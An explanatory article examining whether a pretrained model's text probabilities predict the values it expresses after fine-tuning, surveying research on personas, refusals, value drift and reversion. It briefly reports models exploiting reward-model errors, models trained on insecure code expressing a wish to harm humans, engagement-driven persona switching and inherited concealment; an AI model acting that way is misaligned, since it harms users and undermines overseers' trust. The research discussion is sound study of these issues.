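# Whether a pretrained model's text distribution predicts the values it expresses after tuning

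## Base models, tuning and expressed values

A large language model gets its behaviour in two broad stages. In pretraining, a developer trains it to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The result is a base model, which continues text. In post-training, or tuning, developers train the same model further on example conversations and on judgments of its answers, until it behaves as an assistant. Tuned assistants express values in the sense that they give advice and weigh one consideration against another. Researchers disagree about whether the base model's probabilities predict which values the tuned model will express, partly because they use "predict" for several different claims.

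In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compare systems built on different base models using the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Some lean towards "Love" and others towards "Freedom".

### How a base model scores text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to 1. A one-word answer is usually a single token, so its likelihood is one of these probabilities. Suppose that after the question a base model gives "Love" a probability of 0.06 and "Freedom" 0.02. Researchers mostly report the natural logarithms, here −2.81 and −3.91. The difference, 1.10, is the log-odds of "Love" over "Freedom", or the logarithm of the 3 to 1 ratio between their probabilities. The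 remaining 0.92 of the probability covers everything else that might follow, including text that doesn't answer the question.

For a sentence, the model's probabilities multiply. The chance of the whole is the chance of the first word, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

*N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) calculates the probability of "I want English food" using a simple model that predicts each word from only the one before it and was trained on questions people asked a restaurant guide. The probabilities of the four words, and of the sentence ending there, are 0.25, 0.33, 0.0011, 0.5 and 0.68, and their product is 0.000031. Because products like this soon become too small for a computer to store, programs add logarithms instead, and the sum here is about −10.4. A modern model uses all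 the preceding text at each step, but the arithmetic is the same.

The number is small partly because "English" was a rare choice and partly because it is the product of five factors below 1, not because wanting English food is odd. An extra word can never raise the product, so longer answers tend to have lower likelihoods than shorter ones, whatever they mean. If the invented model's answer continues to "Love, without question", with probabilities of 0.2 for the comma, 0.05 for "without" and 0.5 for "question", the whole answer has a likelihood of 0.0003, or −8.11 as a logarithm. That is far below the likelihood of "Freedom", even though the model gave "Love" a much higher probability as the first word.

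Dividing by the number of tokens can over-correct for length. It moves "Love, without question" from last place to first, with an average of −2.03 per token against −2.81 for the bare "Love", because the comma and the final word were easy to predict. Oostermeijer (2026), in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, reports that such over-correction is frequent in multiple-choice tests and proposes a score that includes an explicit assumption about how long answers usually are.

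The per-token average has another defect when comparing base models. EleutherAI, a research group that maintains widely used software for testing models, points out that two models may split the same text into different tokens. They could then assign identical probabilities to every string and still get different averages. Dividing by the number of bytes avoids this. Another option is to subtract the answer's log probability without the prompt, which measures how much the question raised the answer's probability. These rules can rank the same answers differently, so a claim about which answer a base model prefers is incomplete without the rule used. Asking for a one-word answer avoids most of these problems.

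### From base model to assistant

A base model may not answer the question at all. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might follow with "What is the capital of Germany?", as if continuing a list of questions. The question about the greatest thing ever could likewise lead to more quiz questions. The probability of "Love" also presumably differs between a prompt that follows a page of wedding speeches and one that follows a political pamphlet, and neither result can be treated as the base model's definitive answer. Testers often put a few solved examples before the question, so that an answer becomes the natural continuation, and then compare the likelihoods of the candidate answers.

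Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) removes most of this ambiguity. Developers collect example conversations, insert special markers to separate the user's words from the assistant's, and train the model to predict the assistant's words. The objective is still next-token prediction, as in pretraining, but it usually excludes the user's words. After this training, an answer is very likely to follow the marker that opens the assistant's turn. SFT can already affect the values the model expresses. If the assistant in the examples often mentions family and friendship, the model becomes more likely to use such words. The standard recipe of 2022 used roughly ten thousand examples, mainly written by people. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, used about a million, most of them written by other models.

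SFT teaches by imitation, whereas preference tuning uses comparisons. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt, say "Love" and "Freedom", and picks the better one. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) says this lets models "go beyond modeling the distribution of their training data" towards text that people rate highly. It matters who these people are. The paper notes that about half of the raters in one early OpenAI project were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, about half were between 25 and 34, and OpenAI had selected raters for agreement with its researchers' own judgments. In many current datasets, the rater is another language model.

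In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the comparisons first go into a reward model. This is usually a copy of a language model with a new final layer, so that it puts out a single score, r, for an answer. Training fits the scores to the raters' choices through the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(rater picks "Love" over "Freedom") = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_Love − r_Freedom))

Scores of 1.5 and 0.5 mean that the rater should pick "Love" about 73% of the time. So do scores of 101.5 and 100.5, since only the difference counts. The model under training then writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more probable. Without a constraint, the model tends to end up writing text that exploits the reward model's mistakes. Developers therefore add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model's probabilities move away from those of a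 reference model, normally the model as it stood after SFT. The penalty therefore pulls towards a model that has already learned to be an assistant, and only indirectly towards the base model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference model. Lambert describes a side effect in which both answers become less probable, but the rejected one falls further. The lost probability must go to other answers, possibly ones that no rater saw. In theory, RLHF and DPO have the same target, the reference model's probabilities reweighted by reward, so Christian and colleagues call the reward model explicit in RLHF and implicit in DPO.

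This classic outline dates from around 2022. Leading developers now run many rounds of tuning, add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and may train a final model to imitate several specialist ones. Some also do character training. In the version Anthropic has described, researchers write down traits, and the model then writes questions relevant to a trait, answers them, and ranks its own answers by how well they fit the trait, without human comparisons. Much additional training can therefore come between a base model's 0.06 for "Love" and what an assistant tells a user.

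### What counts as an expressed value

Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, define a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a model's response to a subjective question. They judge this from the responses and make no claim about the model's intrinsic properties. In their opening example, a student asks for career advice, and the reply has to weigh financial security, personal fulfilment and family expectations, even if it doesn't say so. If a user complains that a job does not match what the employer promised, an assistant that suggests reshaping the role expresses the value of personal agency, while one that suggests using the time to build new skills expresses professional growth.

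This sense of "value" leaves out what a model represents internally. Researchers can find directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as flattery by comparing its activity when instructions call for the trait and when they forbid it. A model needs a representation of this kind for cruelty to write a convincing villain, so finding one reveals little about whether cruelty affects the model's answer when the student asks about careers.

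The values a model reports can also differ from those it expresses in its advice. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) separates the two by giving a model different tasks on the same scenario. In one task, the model marks each of ten basic human values as something to encourage, discourage or leave alone when advising the user. In others, it writes the advice, with or without reasoning first.

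By this standard, the question about the greatest thing ever provides weak evidence. The answer counts as an expressed value because Huang and colleagues include considerations that a response states as well as those it demonstrates. But it is close to self-report, and answering "Love" involves no trade-off. The question is useful because a base model and an assistant can both answer it, and the two answers are short enough to compare by likelihood. A consistent leaning across many such questions would be better evidence about an assistant's values, and a leaning in the advice it gives would be better still.

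### What "predicts" can mean

Someone who has seen only base models' likelihoods might try to forecast three things: which answer a tuned model will favour, which of two base models will produce the assistant more inclined to a given value, and what tuning will change. One of these forecasts can easily be right while another is wrong. Suppose base model A gives "Love" three times the probability of "Freedom", and base model B gives it one and a half times. A forecaster with only these ratios would naturally guess that "Love" will stay ahead in both models, that A will still favour it more than B does, and that tuning will widen the existing leads. The table compares these guesses with three invented tuning runs, showing the odds of "Love" against "Freedom" before and after each.

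| Tuning run | Model A | Model B | "Love" stays ahead | A still leans to "Love" more than B | Lead widens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters prefer "Freedom" | 3 → 0.5 | 1.5 → 0.25 | No | Yes | No |
| Raters compare each model's own answers | 3 → 2 | 1.5 → 4 | Yes | No | Only in B |
| Raters prefer the more familiar answer | 3 → 9 | 1.5 → 2.25 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

When raters prefer "Freedom", tuning divides both ratios by six. Both assistants now favour the answer that their base models ranked lower, so the base likelihoods predict the wrong answer for each. The likelihoods would still help someone choose between A and B, because A remains more inclined towards "Love" than B by the same factor as before.

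The result is the opposite when raters compare each model's own answers. A and B produce different answers, so the raters see different pairs, and the two models move by different amounts in different directions. "Love" wins in every case, and the order of the models reverses. All three guesses are correct only when raters happen to prefer answers that were already likely under the base models, and in that case the base likelihoods provide information about the raters as well as the models.

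Lambert notes that testers commonly score base models by likelihood and tuned models by the text they generate. A comparison of a model before and after tuning may therefore use two different measuring methods, and some of the apparent change in values could come from that difference.

### The disagreement and what hangs on it

The Cosmos Institute's 2026 essay *Alignment By Default?* holds that a model gains a rough sense of what people count as helpful, fair or harmful by predicting human text, and that tuning selects from what the model has learned. According to the essay, the standard view is that a base model is raw capability and that tuning sets the values. A third position is that text likelihoods are not values, because they record what tends to follow what in writing. The essay raises a version of this objection, noting that being able to play a saint and a villain equally well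 does not make an actor a saint.

Developers have to act on some answer to this question, even without a theory. Christian and colleagues conclude that, for those who build on open models, picking a base model is as much a choice of values as of performance. That advice depends on the order of base models surviving tuning, and it could be sound even if base likelihoods were useless for forecasting any particular answer. Filtering pretraining data relies on a similar assumption, since the developer is in effect comparing a filtered base model with an unfiltered one and hoping the difference survives tuning. If it doesn't, a lot of computing can be wasted. For DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from 2025, Lambert puts pretraining of the underlying base model at 2.8 million GPU hours and the reinforcement learning at 147,000. Tuning has since taken a growing share of computing, but a developer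 who finds the wrong values in a finished assistant would still much rather repeat the tuning than the pretraining.

When to test a model's values depends on whether the base model's likelihoods predict which answer the tuned model will favour. If they do, developers can look for problems in the base model and fix them before tuning. Otherwise, a clean result from the base model is falsely reassuring, and developers have to test after tuning and again after each later round that could change the answers. If testers could reliably predict what tuning will change, they would also know which answers to recheck first.

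## The view that tuning selects from what pretraining learned

Harry Law's Cosmos Institute essay *Alignment By Default?* argues against an older picture of advanced AI, in which a system pursues an objective that its designers specified, and nothing about being intelligent makes the objective a decent one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Law accepts the thesis as a point of logic but thinks it misleads people about language models, which become competent by predicting text that people wrote. In his view, they can't do that well without picking up people's norms.

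He says a model must represent something about how arguments work to predict the next word of a complex argument, and something about moral reasoning to predict the next word when someone is weighing a moral choice. Most of what it learns is simpler. For example, from millions of Reddit posts that declare taxes dumb without any moral philosophy, a model learns that "taxes" often comes with disapproval and that certain complaints draw certain replies.

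Law doubts that a model could learn what words mean and stay indifferent to the norms, because part of knowing what "please" means is knowing that it calls for a response. He grants that this is a long way from having a full idea of what is fair or honest, and suggests only that the two may lie on a continuum. This is the weakest step in the argument, because people who write scam letters have an excellent command of politeness and are still dishonest.

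Law calls what the model has absorbed a "normative prior", and says that it shapes what a base model is likely to write when nobody steers it elsewhere. He doesn't claim that base models are safe, since they will write toxic text if the prompt sets up a toxic character. "Knowing what helpfulness looks like does not make it the default," he writes. Tuning makes it the default by giving more weight to helpful text that the model could already produce. If so, later training on a small number of harmful examples can remove the assistant's good habits, but the model will still represent the difference between help and harm.

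The view leaves open how much tuning can reorder the base model's answers. If tuning raises an answer's probability from 1% to 90%, it has still selected something that was already there. Predicting a particular answer therefore requires a further assumption, either that tuning mostly keeps the likelier answers ahead or about what guides the selection. Law also includes bluffing, corner-cutting and concealment in what models inherit, because they "inherit all of us". That makes it harder to predict behaviour from the view, since both good and bad behaviour fit it.

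His evidence that base models carry human norms comes from strategic games. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of base and tuned models on 10,050 decisions people had made in games of several rounds, such as bargaining over money. They showed each model the game so far and recorded the probabilities it gave to words like "accept" and "reject". The base model's probabilities correlated better with people's decisions in 213 comparisons, and the tuned model's in 22. Base models still did better by five to one when both models got the same plain prompt. Tuned models did better on single-round games, by about four to one, and in the first round of longer games, before the players had any history to react to. The researchers conclude that tuning pulls models towards how people ought to play, and away from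 how they do play once they start to retaliate and return favours.

Law takes this as support, because the base model covers a wider range of human behaviour and tuning narrows it. The result does show that base likelihoods contain information about people. But tuning shifted the probabilities towards textbook play, and to predict the tuned model, a forecaster would have needed to know the direction of that shift as well as the base model's probabilities.

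### What would refute Law

Law acknowledges that his view can look unfalsifiable and names two observations that would count against it. One is that changing a prompt's framing does not affect base models' tendency towards human behaviour. The other is that tuning can align an agent whose training data contained nothing from humans (no language, demonstrations or reward signals) as readily as it aligns a language model.

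Neither observation would do much to show whether Law or his opponents are right. Any model that predicts text well must respond to framing, since people write differently in a eulogy than in a ransom note. Someone who thinks tuning sets the values would expect this too. The comparison with an agent that has no human data is a stricter test, but its result is hard to interpret. Such an agent couldn't follow an instruction in English, so if tuning failed, the cause might be that the agent lacked language, not that it lacked norms. If the ban on human reward signals extends to tuning, it also removes much of what tuning normally uses.

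A better test would check whether assistants favour the same answers that their base models favour without steering. Law comes closer to a useful test when he predicts that richer pretraining should bring some gains in alignment "for free", without extra work on tuning. Comparing successive commercial assistants can't settle this because, as he notes, an improvement from one Claude model to the next could also come from better data or other interventions.

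### Selecting a character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic give the idea of selection a more definite form, crediting the general idea to earlier writers. They start from the fact that text describes many people. They gave the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a story in which Linda asks David, an ex-colleague, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. The model continued the story by having David write her a lukewarm reference, which requires some representation of what David wants. Marks and colleagues call such simulated characters personas. They propose that tuning refines one of them, the Assistant, and that its traits largely determine how the finished system behaves.

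On this account, each tuning example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. In the strictest version, which Marks and colleagues consider somewhat too strong, tuning works like Bayesian updating. A character's weight after training is proportional to its weight before, multiplied by the probability that this character would have produced the examples:

P(character | examples) ∝ P(character) × P(examples | character)

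Suppose a base model's answers to the question about the greatest thing ever come from two characters. A forum commenter, with 80% of the weight, answers "Love" 70% of the time and "Freedom" 30%. A careful adviser, with the other 20%, answers "Love" 30% of the time and "Freedom" 70%. Overall, "Love" leads by 62% to 38%. A developer then tunes the model on patient explanations of tax forms, which the adviser is 20 times as likely as the commenter to have written. The odds of the adviser over the commenter rise from 1:4 to 5:1, so "Freedom" now leads by 63% to 37%, although none of the examples mentioned either word.

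Law forecasts from what the bulk of human text makes likely, whereas the persona account of Marks and colleagues forecasts from what the selected character would say, and that character may be rare in the text. A tester who accepts their account should give the base model a conversation with the Assistant, rather than the bare question, and measure the likelihoods in that context. Even that might fail if the tuning examples select a different character from the one the prompt suggests. To forecast what tuning will change, the tester would also need to know the tuning data and which traits go together in the base model.

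The best evidence for the account comes from cases where training on a narrow task changes unrelated behaviour. Marks and colleagues cite experiments in which models learned to write insecure code and then expressed a desire to harm humans. Models that learned to use archaic bird names went on to say that the United States has 38 states, as if it were still the 19th century. Both results make sense if training selects a type of person and not just a habit. When researchers kept the insecure code but changed the users' messages to ask for it, the broader misbehaviour went away. This also fits the account, since writing insecure code on request is no sign of malice.

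Other evidence comes from models' internal activity. In GPT-4o, researchers found a pattern of activity that strongly controls this kind of misbehaviour and is also active on quotes from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Another pattern, which tracks how assistant-like a speaker is, already exists in base models. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that researchers can detect emotional content in base models' internal activity as accurately as in tuned models'. But these representations are weak evidence of the values a model will express, since a model can also represent cruelty just to write a convincing villain. Marks and colleagues also warn that representations left over from pretraining may be the easiest to interpret, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

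This evidence is also weaker because the best-known results came before the account was stated in 2026, so the account did not predict them. If the models that wrote insecure code had stayed pleasant in conversation, a defender could have said that most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious. A defender can reply that the code in those experiments added security holes for no apparent reason, and that the bird names are hard to explain any other way.

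*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona* reports a more direct test. The experimenters trained a tuned model on documents stating that "Qwen3" believes something false. If the model acts as it predicts "Qwen3" would, it should act on the belief. It did so moderately when the belief was harmless, much less when acting on it would harm the user, and not at all when the statement appeared only in the prompt. The model's expectation that "Qwen3" is harmless may have outweighed the documents, but the result could equally mean that predicting a character explains only part of what the model does.

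*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) also provides some evidence on how well characters persist through training, by examining how persona effects change between stages. The effects generally kept their direction, but some changed much more in size than others. A model could become more responsive to personas overall but less responsive to one attribute. If this holds widely, tests before tuning would predict the direction of a persona's effect more reliably than its size.

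### Agency outside the Assistant

Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a system's behaviour the Assistant explains. One possibility is that the underlying model has goals of its own and only plays the Assistant, as an actor might. Another is that the model has no goals and runs the characters as an operating system runs programs. In an intermediate case they describe, a developer who rewards user engagement might end up with a model that switches to whichever character keeps the user talking, although no single character has that aim. Such a drive would come from tuning, so a tester could study every character in the base model without finding it.

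They report one experiment in which tuning also affected how the model continued a user's message. In the message, the user promised one task if a coin landed heads and another if it landed tails, and the text stopped just before the result. In one version, heads meant a probability problem about dice, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water supply. The tuned model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over 50 variants, it systematically favoured the outcome that led to its preferred task, while its base model typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

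The missing word was part of the user's text, so the Assistant wasn't choosing it. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may affect everything the model writes, or that the model itself may have acquired the preferences. In either case, the base model's probabilities for the same text showed no sign of the effect. Marks and colleagues also expect that much larger tuning runs would leave more room for behaviour that no character from pretraining had. But they did not notice their account becoming less useful during 2025, when developers greatly expanded tuning.

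### An experiment on Qwen3 base models

Law expects larger models to be more deeply aligned, and his essay prompted someone to test this over a weekend. The write-up, *Are base models aligned by default?*, is anonymous and undated, and no signed version seems to exist. The experimenter wrote 28 scenarios in which an AI assistant faces a dubious situation, such as a request to write an email impersonating a bank. Each prompt ended with "I would choose to", and the experimenter recorded the 20 most likely next tokens in each of five Qwen3 base models.

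Each scenario had its own lists of pro-social words, like "refuse" and "decline", and anti-social words, like "help", "write" and "draft". The pro-social share is the probability of the pro-social words divided by the probability of all the listed words. In other versions the last sentence began "As a moral person" or "As an immoral person". The table gives averages over the scenarios.

| Parameters | Pro-social share, no description | Probability of pro-social words | Probability of anti-social words | Share as a moral person minus share as an immoral person |
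|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.150 | 0.04 |
| 1.7B | 0.37 | 0.052 | 0.107 | 0.50 |
| 4B | 0.55 | 0.060 | 0.069 | 0.75 |
| 8B | 0.67 | 0.069 | 0.034 | 0.84 |
| 14B | 0.76 | 0.115 | 0.035 | 0.81 |

The last column shows that larger models distinguish more sharply between moral and immoral people, as expected, since they are better at using concepts generally. More interestingly, the share without any description rose, and at 14B it was much closer to the moral version than to the immoral one, instead of staying about halfway between them. The raw probabilities changed too, so the rise isn't just a product of the division. When the experimenter removed the scenario and left only "I would choose to", the listed words had almost no probability, so the larger models don't simply favour "refuse" everywhere.

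However, most of the probability lay outside the lists. At 14B, the listed words held 0.15 of all the probability, or about a fifth of what the top 20 tokens held. In one scenario, a user wants a colleague's article reworded so that someone can submit it as their own. The 14B model's share is 1.00, but this is based on about 1% of the top-20 probability. The most likely continuations were a colon and rows of underscores, as in a fill-in-the-blank worksheet. The write-up advises caution about the 0.6B result for a similar reason, yet the listed words had as much probability there as at 14B.

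The lists also leave out important words, such as "comply", which was the most likely continuation in the immoral version of the bank email but counted as neither pro-social nor anti-social. Scores varied a lot between scenarios. The 14B model scored 0.43 on a fake news article about a politician, and every model scored 0.00 when a fourteen-year-old asked how to get alcohol.

Refusing was the main pro-social option throughout, and the experiment had no harmless requests for comparison. A model that had become more likely to refuse any request would have scored just as well. The experimenter also didn't test any tuned models. The results are consistent with Law's prediction about base models, but they can't show whether a base model's share predicts how its assistant will behave.

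### Refusals and assistant text in pretraining data

The Qwen3 results could also come from examples of assistant behavior in the pretraining data, a cause that has little to do with human norms. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, web text has come to include conversations in which an assistant turns down improper requests. Some developers also add synthetic text and example instructions to their pretraining data. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) left Qwen3-8B-Base out of their safety measurements because, they say, the released checkpoints "already incorporate safety alignment".

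Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, measured refusals in three earlier base models. They presented each of 100 harmful requests as a user's turn in a conversation and counted replies that began with phrases like "I cannot". On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests and their tuned versions refused 90%. Both refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models weren't refusing at random.

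To study the mechanism, they compared a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests and extracted a direction associated with refusal. Adding this direction to the base models' activity raised refusals of harmful requests to over 88%. Removing it from the base versions of Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 almost eliminated refusals. In these two models, tuning seems to have strengthened a mechanism that already existed, as expected under the selection view.

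Both of those models came after ChatGPT, but LLaMA 1 has older web data and behaved differently. Its base model still refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, whereas the tuned version gave long, moralising explanations. When the researchers strengthened the base model's own refusal direction, it often output claims that it didn't understand the request or couldn't help. Removing the direction didn't stop it refusing. Kissane and colleagues think tuning may have changed this model's mechanisms more, but they note that LLaMA 1 is also less capable, which could explain the difference.

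The discussion under their post adds results for Pythia 12B, whose pretraining data is public. The model refused 13% of harmful requests in a bare conversation format. When the prompt first described an assistant that gives helpful, detailed and polite answers, it refused all of them, though in many of these refusals it again claimed to be unable to comply. One sentence about the character changed the rate far more than one would expect if the model had a fixed tendency to refuse. This fits the persona account better than a forecast from average text. Commenters also noted that Qwen2's pretraining data included text from earlier Qwen models and "high-quality multi-task instruction data", and that Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data.

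Results from LLaMA 1 and Pythia suggest that a model can learn to refuse from text written before there were modern assistants to copy, which supports Law's view. But the clearest evidence that tuning strengthens an existing mechanism comes from models whose pretraining data may have included output from previously tuned models. This may help someone who only wants to forecast an assistant's answers, because base likelihoods could predict them better when the base model has learned from transcripts of similar assistants. But those likelihoods would then partly reflect how developers tuned earlier models, so they would be weaker evidence that ordinary human writing leads a model towards decent values.

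Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Pretraining* that pretraining text about AI can affect the assistant's behavior, and Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherit leanings from pretraining. Repeating the Qwen3 experiment on models of several sizes, pretrained only on text from before ChatGPT, could distinguish between the two explanations of its results.

### Reverting to pretraining behaviour

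Law also relies on a 2024 finding that tuned models tend to slide back. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, compared a model to springs joined end to end, one for each dataset in its training. Larger datasets are stiffer springs. When a little further training disturbs the model, they argued, the effects satisfy

F ∝ |Dᵢ| × ΔKLᵢ

where |Dᵢ| is the size of dataset i and ΔKLᵢ is how much further the model's probabilities move from that dataset. F is the same for every dataset, just as joined springs all carry the same force. If pretraining used a thousand times as much data as tuning, the disturbance would move the model a thousand times as far from the tuning data as from the pretraining data.

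Ji and colleagues tuned small models on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews and then on up to 2,000 negative ones. The models with more positive training started out more positive, but their positivity fell faster before levelling off. Experiments with safe and unsafe answers gave a similar pattern, and the early drop was steeper in larger models and in those with more pretraining. The theory depends on an assumption about how probability is spread over the data, and Ji and colleagues didn't test the effect over a full course of pretraining and tuning. Training on negative reviews would also make a model more negative anyway, so the fall alone doesn't show that the model was returning to its pretrained state.

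Later work also finds reversion but complicates the explanation. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) finds that the training examples that cause the most reversion are those furthest from what the tuned model would have predicted. Huang, Chen and Dong trained models to answer safely and then trained them on ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. The models still became less safe, and did so faster when the safety examples had been narrow. This result is much less ambiguous than the film-review experiment, because nothing in the later data called for unsafe answers.

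They also found that reversion works in both directions. Models that had learned to misbehave returned to their earlier level after a few steps of training on benign answers. Quickly losing good behaviour or recovering from misbehaviour is therefore not evidence of which values pretraining favours, since recent tuning may be easy to undo in either case.

The reversal is also incomplete. Huang, Chen and Dong took models whose behaviour had returned to roughly its original level and repeated the first round of training. The longer that first round had lasted, the faster the models relearned. In their experiments, two models with similar measured behaviour could respond quite differently to the same further training, so a forecaster would need to know a model's training history as well as its current answers. Their theory covers only supervised fine-tuning on limited data, and they don't know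 whether it holds at industrial scale.

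## The view that tuning sets the values

If tuning sets an assistant's values, a developer should be able to get assistants that favour opposite answers from one base model by changing only the tuning data. The arithmetic of supervised fine-tuning gives a reason to expect this. Suppose 70% of the example conversations answer the question about the greatest thing ever with "Freedom" and 30% with "Love". Training adjusts p, the model's probability of "Freedom", to make the examples as likely as possible, which means minimising

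loss = −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

The minimum is at p = 0.7, whatever the base model's probability was. With enough training, base models that started at 3 to 1 for "Love" and 3 to 1 against it would both reach 0.7. The KL penalty in later preference tuning wouldn't restore the difference, since it normally pulls the model being tuned towards the SFT model.

The argument covers only questions that appear in the tuning examples. Users ask about far more than any tuning set contains, and the model's answers to those other questions depend on how it generalises. The view therefore needs evidence that ordinary tuning data change a model's answers to questions the data were not written to address.

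### Which stage moves the values

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes by testing models repeatedly during tuning. They prepared 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" At each checkpoint the model wrote five answers to every question, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. The averages over a topic's 50 questions give the model's position on that topic. This measures a model's conclusions more than its reasons, since opposing immigration on economic grounds counts the same as opposing it on cultural grounds.

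In one study, researchers tuned four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on one of two popular datasets: WildChat, which contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, which contains synthetic instructions and answers. In Llama 3 3B, WildChat raised the share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, and most of the change came in the first tenth of training. Alpaca raised the share of neutral answers by 1 point and of supportive answers by 15. The two datasets had similar effects on Qwen3 4B. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them views on immigration, so this is good evidence that ordinary tuning data can change a model's stance.

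However, a move towards neutrality may not change the balance between the two sides. Suppose a base model supports immigration in 45% of its answers, opposes it in 15% and is neutral in 40%. If neutral answers rise to 78% and the other two shrink in proportion, support falls to 16.5% and opposition to 5.5%. The assistant is now usually neutral, but support still outnumbers opposition 3 to 1. Comparing the base model's likelihoods for the two sides would therefore correctly predict which side the assistant takes more often, though not that it usually takes neither.

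Bhatia and colleagues trained the SFT models further with three preference-tuning methods: PPO, the standard algorithm for RLHF; DPO; and SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. They describe the further changes with standard preference data as minimal. That description fits some of their results, such as a 5-point rise in support on abortion under PPO. But SimPO raised support on immigration by 18 points, more than SFT on Alpaca did, and support on climate change by 27.

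Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small changes to standard preference datasets, in which the chosen and rejected answers usually take the same stance and differ in style or tone. To test this, they had another model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, and always marked the same side as better. When they preferred the supporting answers, DPO raised support on immigration in Llama 3 3B by 53 points. When they preferred the opposing answers, the model moved toward opposition but didn't adopt it as its main stance. PPO hardly moved the model in either direction, though weakening the KL penalty allowed larger shifts. So preference tuning can change a model's stance considerably if the paired answers take different stances and the penalty is weak enough.

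DPO had a larger effect in Olmo 3 7B, an open model whose developers released every training stage. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, found that safety-related values rose during SFT and fell during DPO. According to a longer account, *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, the test used 43,960 queries that each implicitly asked the model to choose between two of 265 values. A judge model rated every reply from strongly opposing to strongly favouring each value. The researchers treated the ratings as results of matches between values and ranked the values at each stage with the Bradley–Terry formula, which reward models also use. The ranking changed most during instruction SFT and DPO, less during an earlier round of SFT on reasoning, and least during the final reinforcement learning. They suggest that the last stage did little because its rewards came only from checkable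 answers.

Both projects find large changes during SFT, as the view requires. Their results on preference tuning differ, possibly because they measured different things. The two responses in a standard preference pair rarely differ in their stance on abortion, but they can easily differ in whether they comply with a questionable request, and most of the change in Olmo concerned such compliance.

### Values that track refusal

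Sun and colleagues also tried to predict how DPO would change the model's values without running it. For each value, they found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to answers favouring that value. Then, for each pair of answers in the preference data, they subtracted the model's activity on the rejected answer from its activity on the chosen one, and measured how far the difference pointed in each value's direction. Values with a high average should rise in the ranking. The predicted changes had a rank correlation of 0.741 with the actual ones, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

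Sun and colleagues warn against reading the accuracy of this forecast from the tuning data as strong support for the view that tuning sets the values. A model shows many of the 265 values by refusing. For example, the answer that most favours intellectual property rights may be a refusal to copy something. If DPO makes a model less willing to refuse, all such values fall together, and a method that detects only the drop in refusals will get much of the ranking right. The researchers conclude that most of the change during DPO was of this kind, and that their method probably detected it. The 0.741 may therefore reflect a single successful forecast, of reduced refusal, more than 265 separate ones.

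The problem extends beyond Olmo. For each value, the researchers calculated how many of the answers that favour it most strongly are refusals, and compared this with the value rankings of 12 leading assistants. The values associated with refusing ranked high in Claude models and low in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. A reader might take those rankings to show 265 differences in character when the models differ mainly in how often they refuse. The weekend experiment on Qwen3 base models had the same weakness.

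The researchers then built a second test with milder queries and no refusals among the reference answers. Changes in values still correlated with the refusal scores from the first test, though less strongly. This may reflect a broader tendency towards caution that affects many values. Their methods sometimes did better than refusal alone could explain. Even so, *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* calls the overall results on prediction "somewhat inconclusive".

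### Setting opinions by choosing the data

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) avoided some of these difficulties by controlling the opinions in the tuning data. They took Pew Research Center survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers. They wrote 25 paraphrases of each training question and built eleven datasets, in which the share of examples with one group's answers ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

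The researchers tuned three base models in five ways, all starting with SFT. One used SFT alone, and the others added DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, is a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and makes those that score above their average more probable. The researchers then counted how often each model's answers matched each group's majority.

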